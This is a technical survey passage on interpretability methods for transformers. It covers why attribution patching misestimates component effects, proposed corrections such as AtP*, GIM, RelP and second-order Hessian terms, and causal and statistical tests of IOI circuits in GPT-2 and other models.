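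In transformers, saturation is common in the attention softmax. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its position follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the position's score, measured relative to the other positions, falls from 5 to −5. The weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of −0.99. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0066, so the first-order estimate of the change is −0.07. When Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and true rankings in Pythia-12B, many of the components ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights.

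### Shared values and opposing routes

When several attended positions hold similar information, the softmax also hides the importance of their attention scores. Edin and colleagues derived the effect on the gradient. If *s*ⱼ is the weight on position *j*, and *g*ⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, the gradient for the attention score is

*s*ⱼ(*g*ⱼ − Σₖ *s*ₖ*g*ₖ).

The sum is the attention-weighted average of *g* over all positions. If every position with substantial weight contributes equally, *g*ⱼ equals this average and the gradient is zero. Here the gradient correctly predicts that changing one score alone has no effect, so the problem is redundancy rather than estimation error.

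Errors can also arise when a component affects the answer by two opposing routes. Its direct contribution to the logits may favour the right answer while its effect through later components works against it. When the two effects nearly cancel, a modest percentage error in either one can be as large as the total effect. Kramár and colleagues examined one neuron whose direct effect was 12.2 times as large as its total effect. If the total is 1, the indirect effect is −11.2, so overestimating its size by about 9% would bring the estimated total to zero.

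### Changing the backward pass

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, makes two changes to attribution patching. The first deals with saturated attention. For each query or key, AtP\* calculates the attention weights that the patch would produce, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example above, it would use the true change of −0.99 and approximate only the effects after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

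The second change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's output. If a component's effect through layer 9 cancels its direct effect, blocking layer 9 makes the direct effect visible. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates. The method can also reveal some components whose total effect really is small because later layers compensate for them.

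On a factual prompt in Pythia-12B, the softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components, while GradDrop raised several neurons that had ranked far too low. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They therefore recommend using both corrections for single prompt pairs. For larger datasets, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

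They also offer a way to bound how much a search could have missed. The method patches random subsets of components and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. It uses these averages to calculate an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect outside the top of the ranking. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up. If two components are interchangeable, patching one matters only in subsets that also contain the other, so small subsets will rarely reveal either.

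GIM, the method of Edin and colleagues, is aimed at redundancy within attention. It leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and values of 1, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 changes the weights to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. For either of the first two positions, the expression above rises from 0.010 to 0.042.
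- It treats the scaling factor in layer normalization as a constant, so that the gradient ignores the rescaling that partly compensates for a missing component.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, such as a query and a key.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters by ablating components cumulatively in order of score. GIM identified influential components more faithfully than the other gradient methods they compared. Cumulative ablation suits this test because it can remove interchangeable components together.

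*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that distributes credit for an output backwards through a network and is designed to keep the total constant. RelP treats the normalization factor as a constant, as GIM does. For an activation function such as GELU, which computes *x* · Φ(*x*), it holds Φ(*x*) constant, so the coefficient is the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. Other rules hold attention weights constant and split credit equally where two quantities multiply. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching.

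RelP improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Over 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching scores for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.006 with actual patching results, compared with 0.956 for RelP. Ranking MLP layers by uncorrected scores can therefore be almost worthless. Arora and colleagues, who developed the same method independently, found that it beat integrated gradients in almost all their comparisons while using one backward pass instead of ten. They also report that it performed best on the MIB benchmark.

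Holding attention weights constant prevents credit from passing through a head's queries or keys. This is a problem for a task like IOI, where the S-Inhibition heads act mainly by changing the Name Movers' queries. A researcher may get good scores for the heads that copy the name but miss the heads that determine which name they copy.

EAP-GP changes the inputs at which gradients are calculated. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one connection on the IOI task and found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the straight path that EAP-IG follows from one prompt to the other. With only five points on the path, some of them therefore add little information. EAP-GP chooses its path step by step, each time moving in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted prompt, and then averages the gradients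 along that path.

This method improved circuit faithfulness by up to 17.7% across six tasks and versions of GPT-2 from small to XL. The evidence for it is mainly empirical. The method multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, which is the usual integrated-gradients formula for a straight path but not for a curved one.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error itself. Let *δ* = *a*′ − *a* be the change in a component's output, and let *H* be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *M* with respect to that output. The difference between the true patching effect and the first-order estimate is

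error = ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + Φ(*δ*), with |Φ(*δ*)| ≤ *L*₃‖*δ*‖³/6.

The first term is the second-order correction from the saturation example. Φ is the remainder, and *L*₃ measures how quickly the curvature changes between *a* and *a*′. In the saturation example the curvature is constant, so Φ is zero.

*H* reflects how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between *H* and the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large. Using the neuron's own curvature as a correction produced errors of more than 750%, far worse than making no correction.

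To decide which estimates to distrust, they calculate a reliability score:

*R* = |*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*| / (2 |*estimate*|).

If *R* is much less than 1, the missing second-order term is small compared with the estimate, but if *R* is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, flagging scores with *R* above 0.3 caught 89% of the scores that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged scores were that far off.

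The correction adds ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* to the original estimate. The full matrix *H* is far too large to compute, but the correction needs only the product *Hδ*, called a Hessian-vector product. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second differentiates the dot product of that gradient with *δ* to give *Hδ*. If the patch is large, a multi-step version divides *δ* into *K* equal steps and makes a second-order estimate at each. This takes 2*K* backward passes and reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of *K*².

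The sigmoid shows why several steps may be necessary. Both rows of the table below show how much a position's attention weight changes when its attention score falls by 10.

| Score before and after | True change | First-order estimate | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to −5 | −0.99 | −0.07 | −0.39 | −0.99 |
| 2 to −8 | −0.88 | −1.05 | −5.05 | −0.92 |

In the first row, one step recovers only part of the missing effect. In the second, the first-order estimate was already close, but the curve bends sharply at the starting point and one step extrapolates that bend. This gives a change of −5.05, which is impossible for a weight that must stay between 0 and 1.

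Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in models with up to 9 billion parameters. The next table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
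| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow | 71.4 |

For Pythia-410M on IOI, one correction step overshot and more than doubled the error, while five steps reduced it below its uncorrected level. On factual prompts, most of the error remained even after five steps.

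Curvature may not fully explain these remaining errors. The integrated gradients in this table move one head at a time while the others keep their clean values, so with enough steps they should match actual patching exactly. If curvature were the only problem, going from ten steps to 35 should have reduced the error on Pythia-410M, but the error rose from 17.3% to 18.5%.

In Zhang and Wang's tests, GIM did worse than uncorrected attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, although it did well in Edin and colleagues' tests. The two sets of tests measure different things. Zhang and Wang measure how well a score predicts the effect of patching one head, while GIM is designed to raise the scores of components that matter only in combination.

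Zhang and Wang's correction in principle also handles only one component at a time. They point out that patching several together introduces interaction terms between each pair, which the correction leaves out. However, their appendix describes a faster calculation that computes one product for all heads and then splits it up. Each head's share includes its interactions with the others, so the result differs from correcting each head in isolation. For the OR, the faster calculation would give each component a score of −0.5 instead of 0.

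The correction matters more for MLP layers than for most heads. It lowered the median error for attention heads in GPT-2 small from 5.1% to 1.3%, and for the outputs of whole MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 45.6% to 15.7%. Researchers can save time by correcting only the components that the reliability score flags. In three models, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% to 19% of components, and correcting them lowered the median error by 10% to 30%.

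### The case of head 4.11

An estimation error can change which components are included in a circuit, as head 4.11 illustrates. Zhang and Wang ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of patching them on 50 IOI prompts.

| Method | Score of 4.11 | Rank of 4.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| One corrected step | 0.404 | 12 |

Attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 4.11 by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 26, the size of the hand-found circuit, would have left it out. Its reliability score of 1.32 was far above the threshold of 0.3, so the researcher would have known to check it. After the correction, the top 26 heads were the same as those found by actual patching.

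Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues classify it as a Previous Token head, and their test on random tokens supports that label. We would also expect the "diagonal pattern" that Zhang and Wang describe from a head that always attends to the previous token. Zhang and Wang also swap the labels of 9.9, a Name Mover, and 10.7, a Negative Name Mover. These mistakes don't affect the scores, but they do affect the explanation of why the estimate failed, because it relies on 4.11 detecting repeated names.

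The hand-found circuit already contained 4.11, so the correction only kept an automated search from missing a known component. Zhang and Wang say that their method makes the scores of individual components more accurate but does not by itself address completeness or minimality.

### The missing S-Inhibition heads

An automated search can also miss heads in a circuit. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, used EAP to find an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, keeping only about 6% of the connections. The circuit did not include all the S-Inhibition heads.

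Gu and colleagues attribute this to cooperation, since the heads matter together but have low individual scores. But if the model needed all four heads, as in an AND, noising any one would have a large effect, and EAP should detect it. Low scores would make more sense if the heads partly duplicated one another, or if each head's effect were spread over many weak connections. The estimates could also be wrong, because these heads act through the Name Movers' attention, where the softmax may be saturated. Gu and colleagues did not compare the scores with actual patching, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

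To correct this, they use EAP only for a rough first selection, with a very low threshold that removes the least promising connections but keeps many with weak scores. They then apply Edge Pruning, which tests the remaining connections together. The resulting circuit contained all four S-Inhibition heads.

| Method | Logit difference | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 2,921 |
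| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 3.42 | 1,579 |

Running EAP before Edge Pruning took 46% less time than Edge Pruning alone and was nearly as good. The second stage searches only among the connections that EAP kept, so a component with a score of exactly zero can still be lost in the first stage. Gu and colleagues tested only one task in one model and did not tune the threshold.

### Using a few exact measurements

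A different approach is to patch a small number of components and use the errors to correct the other scores. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, call this method Guided-AP. On a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Patch a small sample drawn evenly from high-scoring and low-scoring components.
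3. Calculate the median error in the sample and add it to every unmeasured estimate.
4. Spend the remaining budget on patching the components with the largest estimates.

This works because the errors on a given prompt often have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 MLP neurons per layer, using 256 exact measurements per layer made the average error 17% to 26% lower than spending the same computing time only on patching the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. A correction calculated from the largest estimates alone made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

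With many prompts, the method can estimate attribution patching's typical error for each component. For attention heads in two Qwen models, using these estimates reduced the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75% to 79%. On IOI, it increased the error in one of the models by 52%, probably because the measurements came mainly from prompts on which a head had a high score.

These gains help little in finding missing components. Adding the same amount to the estimate for every unmeasured component doesn't change their order, and the method did not reliably find more of the ten most important components. The version that learns from many prompts takes exact measurements of high-scoring heads first. On factual prompts, it measured only 13% to 18% of heads, and the others kept their original scores. A head that attribution patching wrongly scores near zero is therefore among the least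 likely to be measured.

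## How to test whether a candidate component matters causally

A gradient score estimates the effect of patching one component, so researchers can check the score by patching that component. This test can miss a component if others can substitute for it, and it can make a component look important only because the patch disrupted the model. Researchers therefore need several interventions before they can say a candidate belongs in a circuit.

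### Patching the candidate alone

The quickest test is to noise the candidate in a clean run to see whether it is necessary, and to denoise it in a corrupted run to see whether it is sufficient. A denoised component already reflects the clean values of everything before it, so Heimersheim and Nanda describe the components that denoising finds as a cross-section of the circuit. If neither test shows an effect, the component may still matter, for instance because a later component cancels its effect.

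The result of activation patching also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two methods: adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, and replacing those tokens with similar ones, such as one name with another. On IOI, they corrupted the second "John", restored one attention head at a time, and counted a head as found if its effect was two standard deviations from the average. With the logit difference as the metric, both methods found only one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition heads. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the test found all three Name Movers.

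Noise also disrupted the mechanism under study. The share of the Name Movers' attention on "Mary" fell from 58% on clean prompts to 26% with noise, when another 21% went to the first "John". Restoring the S-Inhibition heads' values recovered the full logit difference after token replacement (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). By some metrics, head 0.10 looked harmful under noise, although it normally helps. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens whenever a suitable replacement exists.

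They also advise against using probability as the metric, because it can hide harmful components. After token replacement, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to count as a finding, but was easy to identify using the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, but suggest computing several metrics and investigating any disagreement. Accuracy is a poor metric for exploration because, when many components each contribute a little, it attributes the whole effect to whichever one happens to change the answer.

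### Ablating likely substitutes first

If patching the candidate alone does little, the researcher can remove its likely substitutes and test it again. For a candidate *v* and a set of substitutes *S*, this compares

*F*(*M*) − *F*(*M* \ {*v*}) with *F*(*M* \ *S*) − *F*(*M* \ (*S* ∪ {*v*})).

Gong and colleagues ranked the backup heads by how much the second difference exceeded the first.

The same kind of redundancy allows a component to contribute to the answer without being necessary. *MURANO* (2026), which describes a library for running interpretability experiments, gives an example from GPT-2 small. Replacing a single head's output with its output from a corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference most when the head was one of the three Name Movers. But mean-ablating all three together raised the logit difference from 3.484 to 3.520, so the model did slightly better without them.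 Suppose the three heads contribute 2 to the logit difference, and other heads contribute 2 more when these three are removed. Removing the three then has no total effect, even though they do contribute. The two *MURANO* experiments used different replacement values, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

A component can also contribute without doing anything specific to the task. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen and colleagues found that components in layer 0 received a large share of the credit for the answer on every prompt, whether or not a name repeated. When they switched to matched prompts with three different names, the IOI circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the relevant inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the frequency for layer 0 components hardly changed. This comparison helps separate task-specific components from general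 ones, but it isn't decisive, because the frequency also hardly changed for the circuit's own layer 0 heads.

Testing substitutes requires knowing which components they are. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) avoids some of the guesswork in finding them by patching combinations exhaustively. On IOI, it tested all 144 heads separately and in pairs, then all 16,384 subsets of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects. This search could still miss a head that matters only in a group of three or more, because its individual effect might be too small to place it among the 14.

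MLP layers can also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the largest effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times that sum.

### Adding the candidate to the circuit

The next test asks whether the candidate improves the circuit. The researcher runs the circuit with and without it and calculates

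gain = |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| − |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C* ∪ {*v*})|.

A positive gain means that the candidate brings the circuit closer to the full model.

Adding a useful component to a circuit may not improve it if the circuit lacks something the component depends on. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of experiment. The researchers copied parts of a language model trained on English into an otherwise random model, trained the new model further, and measured how much of the original's head start it had. Copying six attention heads alone gave 15% of the head start and copying layer 0 alone gave 14%, but copying both gave 79%, so testing the heads without layer 0 would have greatly underestimated them.

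The gain from adding a component to a circuit can be negative even when the model uses that component. For example, if the circuit's logit difference is already lower than the full model's, adding a Negative Name Mover lowers it further. Researchers should therefore also check whether removing the candidate along with the circuit does more damage than removing the circuit alone.

Researchers must also decide which of the candidate's connections to include. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A head added with all its connections may therefore improve the circuit through routes the researchers never identified.

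### Finding which later components carry the effect

Suppose that patching either of two heads, *A* or a later head *B*, changes the answer. *A* may act only through *B*, or it may affect the answer directly while *B* reads *A*'s output and strengthens or weakens the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases. Path patching can, because *A* has a direct effect on the output only in the second case. It can also reveal a component whose helpful and harmful effects cancel out along different paths.

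The result of path patching depends on which other components, such as the MLP layers, the researcher holds fixed. Path patching also gives the receiving component a mixture of inputs from two prompts, which it might never receive in normal use.

The order of the layers provides a control, because changing a head's output can affect only heads in later layers. When Ahmad and colleagues altered the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9, the change could affect ten of the IOI circuit's heads in layers 10 and 11, but not ten others in layer 8 or earlier. A measured effect on the earlier heads would therefore indicate a measurement error.

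### Comparing with random components and a constant shift

Adding almost any component may change a circuit's score, so researchers need to know how much a random one would change it. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the researchers kept 67 attention heads they had identified as important, along with the late MLP layers, and replaced the outputs of all other heads at the final position. Keeping 67 random heads, or no heads at all, worked no worse. Adding 12 more heads to the circuit made it clearly better than the controls. On one version of the task, the enlarged circuit fell short of the full model's margin by 0.28, compared with 0.65 for about as many random heads from the same layers and 0.69 for no heads.

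The random components should come from the same layers and act at the same token positions, because a component's location affects how much damage or benefit it can produce. In *What Survives the Reset*, adding six random heads from the same layers to layer 0 raised the share of the head start from 14% to 37%. Adding the selected heads raised it to 79%, so random heads produced roughly a third of the selected heads' apparent benefit.

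*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) turns this comparison into a *p*-value. If *b* of *R* random sets score at least as well as the selected set, then

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*R* + 1).

One study selected sets of 100 heads in a model that processes images and text, and tested how well each set could be used to steer the model. None did significantly better than random sets with the same number of heads in each layer (*p* was between 0.14 and 1.00). With 20 random sets, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

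This test can't give strong evidence for a single head in GPT-2 small. Each layer has only 11 other heads to use as controls, so *p* can't fall below 1/12, or about 0.083. Researchers would have to test several candidates together or include controls from other layers.

A candidate might also improve the circuit's average score without explaining anything about individual prompts. The hand-found IOI circuit's logit difference is 0.46 too low on average, so adding 0.46 on every prompt would close the gap completely. To check for this, let *e* be the model's logit difference minus the circuit's on one prompt. Then

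average of *e*² = (average of *e*)² + variance of *e*.

A candidate component should reduce the average squared error more than the best constant shift does, because a constant shift can correct only the average error. Suppose the circuit's output is too low by 3 on one prompt and too high by 1 on another, so the average squared error is 5. The best constant shift adds 1 to both outputs, which lowers the average squared error to 4. A component that adds 3 on the first prompt and subtracts 1 on the second also raises the average output by 1, but it lowers the squared error to 0.

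### Changing the prompts and the ablation

Researchers who try many candidates on the same prompts will find some that help by chance. They should therefore finalize the circuit, then test it on prompts they did not use in the search, preferably with new names and templates.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits that have the same size and come from the same search method, and tests whether the more faithful one also does better on new prompts. When faithfulness was measured with the KL divergence, the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs. The rate was highest for circuits found with EAP-IG.

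The result should also hold under a different ablation. Seth and colleagues note that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Their library reports six diagnostics instead of one faithfulness score.

One reason for such disagreements is that an intervention can put the model into a state it would never enter on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case. Suppose a model's natural states are pairs of numbers within a distance of 1 from the origin, such as (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Combining the first number of the first state with the second number of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the origin and therefore not a natural state, even though each number appears in one.

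Patching a head can make later components respond in ways they never do on ordinary text. The head's new output comes from a real run, but the residual stream combines it with other components' outputs from a different prompt. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching part of an activation changed the answer through a normally dormant pathway, although other researchers dispute how common this is.

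Software can flag suspicious patches. *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far a patched activation *a* lies from the component's normal activations:

*D* = √((*a* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*)),

where *μ* is their mean and *Σ* their covariance matrix. By default it flags values above 2. But *D* grows with the number of dimensions. A head's output in GPT-2 small varies in 64 dimensions, and for a normal distribution with that many dimensions *D* is typically about 8. Unless researchers rescale it, a threshold of 2 would flag almost every ordinary activation, so they should set the threshold using new clean prompts. The library also labels a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is large, but patching a truly important component has a large effect too. A flag is a good reason to try another ablation, but it doesn't show that the original result is wrong.

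### Statistical tests of whole circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned several of these checks into formal tests. They applied these tests to the hand-found IOI and docstring circuits, a simplified greater-than circuit, and an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer. Two artificial models with known circuits passed the first three tests below.

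| Test | Null hypothesis | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Independence | The model's score without the circuit is independent of its normal score | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Minimality | Removing a circuit edge matters more than removing a random added edge in over 90% of comparisons | fails | fails | unclear | passes |
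| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit in less than 90% of comparisons | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing random edges outside it in at most 90% of comparisons | passes | passes | passes | passes |

A circuit passes the equivalence, independence and minimality tests if they do not reject the null hypothesis, but it passes the sufficiency and partial necessity tests only if they do. A test with too little data rarely rejects the null hypothesis, so a lack of data makes the first three tests easier to pass. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real violations.

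The IOI circuit outperformed the model on only 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits on 3% to 10%. In the independence test, some task-relevant information remained after the IOI circuit was removed (*p* = 0.01), which is evidence that the circuit is incomplete, though the test does not show where that information is.

The circuits also contained unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and 50% from the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. They report in the main text that the docstring circuit passed the minimality test, but in an appendix they report that it failed.

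Comparing a circuit with random circuits is a weak test. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, because a random circuit of that size usually still lacks an edge that the task needs. The docstring circuit failed a harder version of the partial necessity test, in which the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit.

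Removing the IOI or greater-than circuit also did more damage than removing every edge in the model, but only when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts. A likely reason is that replacing every edge's value gives the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit's values mixes values from two prompts. Greater damage after removal is therefore not always evidence of a better circuit.

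### The two scores in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues gave their benchmark, MIB, two scores, one for finding the components that help a model do a task and one for finding every component with a strong effect. Let *f* be a circuit's faithfulness, with 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model, and let *k* be the proportion of the model's edges in the circuit. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

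CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k* and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*.

A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. If *f* never exceeds 1, CMD equals 1 − CPR, so the two scores rank methods the same way. The rankings can differ when a circuit outperforms the model, for example because it leaves out the Negative Name Movers. A method whose circuits scored 1.5 at every size would have a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. A perfect copy of the model would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, which is worse on CPR but better on CMD.

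The benchmark joins the results for its ten circuit sizes with straight lines, and the two largest sizes are 50% and 100% of the edges. Even if every circuit with up to 50% of the edges fails completely, the method gets a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75, the same CMD that random scores get on IOI in GPT-2 small.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on MIB. The private test prompts for IOI contained names and objects absent from the public data. One team averaged the scores from three EAP variants and Edge Pruning. Nikankin and colleagues entered their improved method for selecting edges, and a third team scored whole paths from input to output. The table gives the IOI results.

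| Method | GPT-2 small, CPR | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Averaged scores | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Improved edge selection | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| Whole paths | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The benchmark ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so the CPR and CMD values in the same row can come from different circuits. A CPR of 2.43 means the circuits' faithfulness, averaged over all sizes, was 2.43 times that of the full model. Such circuits are good at the task but poor descriptions of how the model behaves.

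*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding harmful components. A small circuit that includes strong harmful heads but too few helpful ones has lower faithfulness and therefore higher CMD. The objection is fair if the goal is to list influential components, but weaker if the circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's behaviour on its own, because a circuit with too few helpful heads fails to do so.

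More recent methods have improved on some of these results. Arora and colleagues found that RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second-best on the other two. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method with another new one, Matryoshka Attribution. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR on MIB, but most of its lead came from circuits that outperformed the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method had the better CMD.

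Both scores measure only faithfulness, so even a perfect CMD would not show that a circuit is complete.

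## Which components attribution adds to the hand-found circuits

Gradient methods and hand searches largely identify the same attention heads as most important for IOI. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small using EAP-IG and their own method, which uses paraphrases of a prompt instead of a corrupted version. With each method, the ten highest-ranked heads were all among the 26 in the hand-found circuit.

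Their method uses gradients with respect to the model's weights rather than its activations. It computes these gradients for 100 IOI prompts with five paraphrases each, then averages over the paraphrases to partly cancel the effects of wording. Within each layer, it uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the variation among the averaged gradients. A head scores highly if its weights account for a large share of these directions and the gradients in its layer point the same way on different prompts.

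| Measure | Spectral method | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-found heads in the top ten | 10 | 10 |
| Average rank of the Name Movers | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Average rank of the S-Inhibition heads | 5.8 | 6.8 |

Agreement is weaker further down the ranking. Over three runs of the spectral method, the top 26 heads included 16 of the 26 hand-found ones, and the top 50 included about 18. The EAP methods did better in this range because they also found Induction and Duplicate Token heads. Their average precision was between 0.86 and 0.89, compared with 0.69 for the spectral method. Average precision is 1 if the hand-found heads fill the first 26 places, and about 0.18 if the order is random.

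### Disputed heads and heads outside the list

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared several rankings of the known IOI heads, including one learned by their own method. At each training step, the method picks a random number *k*, keeps roughly the *k* highest-scoring components at their clean values, and moves the others towards their corrupted values. It then adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. The methods agreed about most of the known heads, but two stood out.

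One is Name Mover 9.6, which the learned ranking placed high but integrated gradients and patching one component at a time placed among the lowest. Arora and colleagues do not explain the difference. When a researcher patches 9.6 alone, the Negative Name Movers and backup heads may compensate so strongly that the head appears useless or harmful. In Wang and colleagues' minimality test, removing 9.6 after the other two Name Movers raised the circuit's score. The learned ranking tests each head while many others have corrupted values, so compensation should interfere less. The prompts may matter too, since patching 9.6 at the last word gave one of the highest recoveries in Munigety's rerun.

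EAP-IG ranked the Name Movers sixth on average in one study, while integrated gradients ranked one of them near the bottom in another. The difference may come from how the studies scored components. The first added up absolute values and the second ranked components by how much they help, so a head with a large negative score would rank high in the first and low in the second.

The other head is 11.2, one of the Backup Name Movers. The methods consistently ranked it as a head to leave out. Wang and colleagues had found that 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it, so its preference for the wrong name is unsurprising. This is a reason to question the label "backup", but the model may still use the head.

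A head outside the list of 26 may get a high attribution score because the gradient overestimates its effect. Alternatively, the hand search may have missed the head, since that search kept only large effects, did not follow every route, and assigned each head to a single token position. The head may also do something that most tasks need.

Using the spectral method, Zhang and colleagues compared 12 tasks and identified seven heads as specific to IOI. The hand-found circuit includes six of them (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.2) but not 8.3. To test the group causally, they kept only the part of the residual stream that lies in the directions associated with these heads. This raised the logit difference by 0.67 on IOI and did not raise it on any other task. However, the text lists seven heads and the results table gives a count of six, so it is unclear whether the test included 8.3.

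Zhang and colleagues also identified nine heads in layers 0 to 2 as important for most tasks. In the same test, the logit difference rose by 0.86 on IOI, more than for the IOI-specific group, and it rose on all 12 tasks. Only one of the nine, head 0.1, is in the hand-found circuit. The other eight are more likely to be general-purpose components than missing parts of the IOI mechanism, but a circuit that must contain everything the model uses would include them.

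On the greater-than task, the method picked out two main heads, 9.1 and 10.7. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found that 9.1 has a large direct effect. Head 10.7 is new to this circuit but is known from IOI as a Negative Name Mover. It usually suppresses repeated tokens, which could help here because "32" is a wrong ending when the starting year is 1732. Zhang and colleagues tested the heads' directions together, so their result does not show how much 10.7 contributes.

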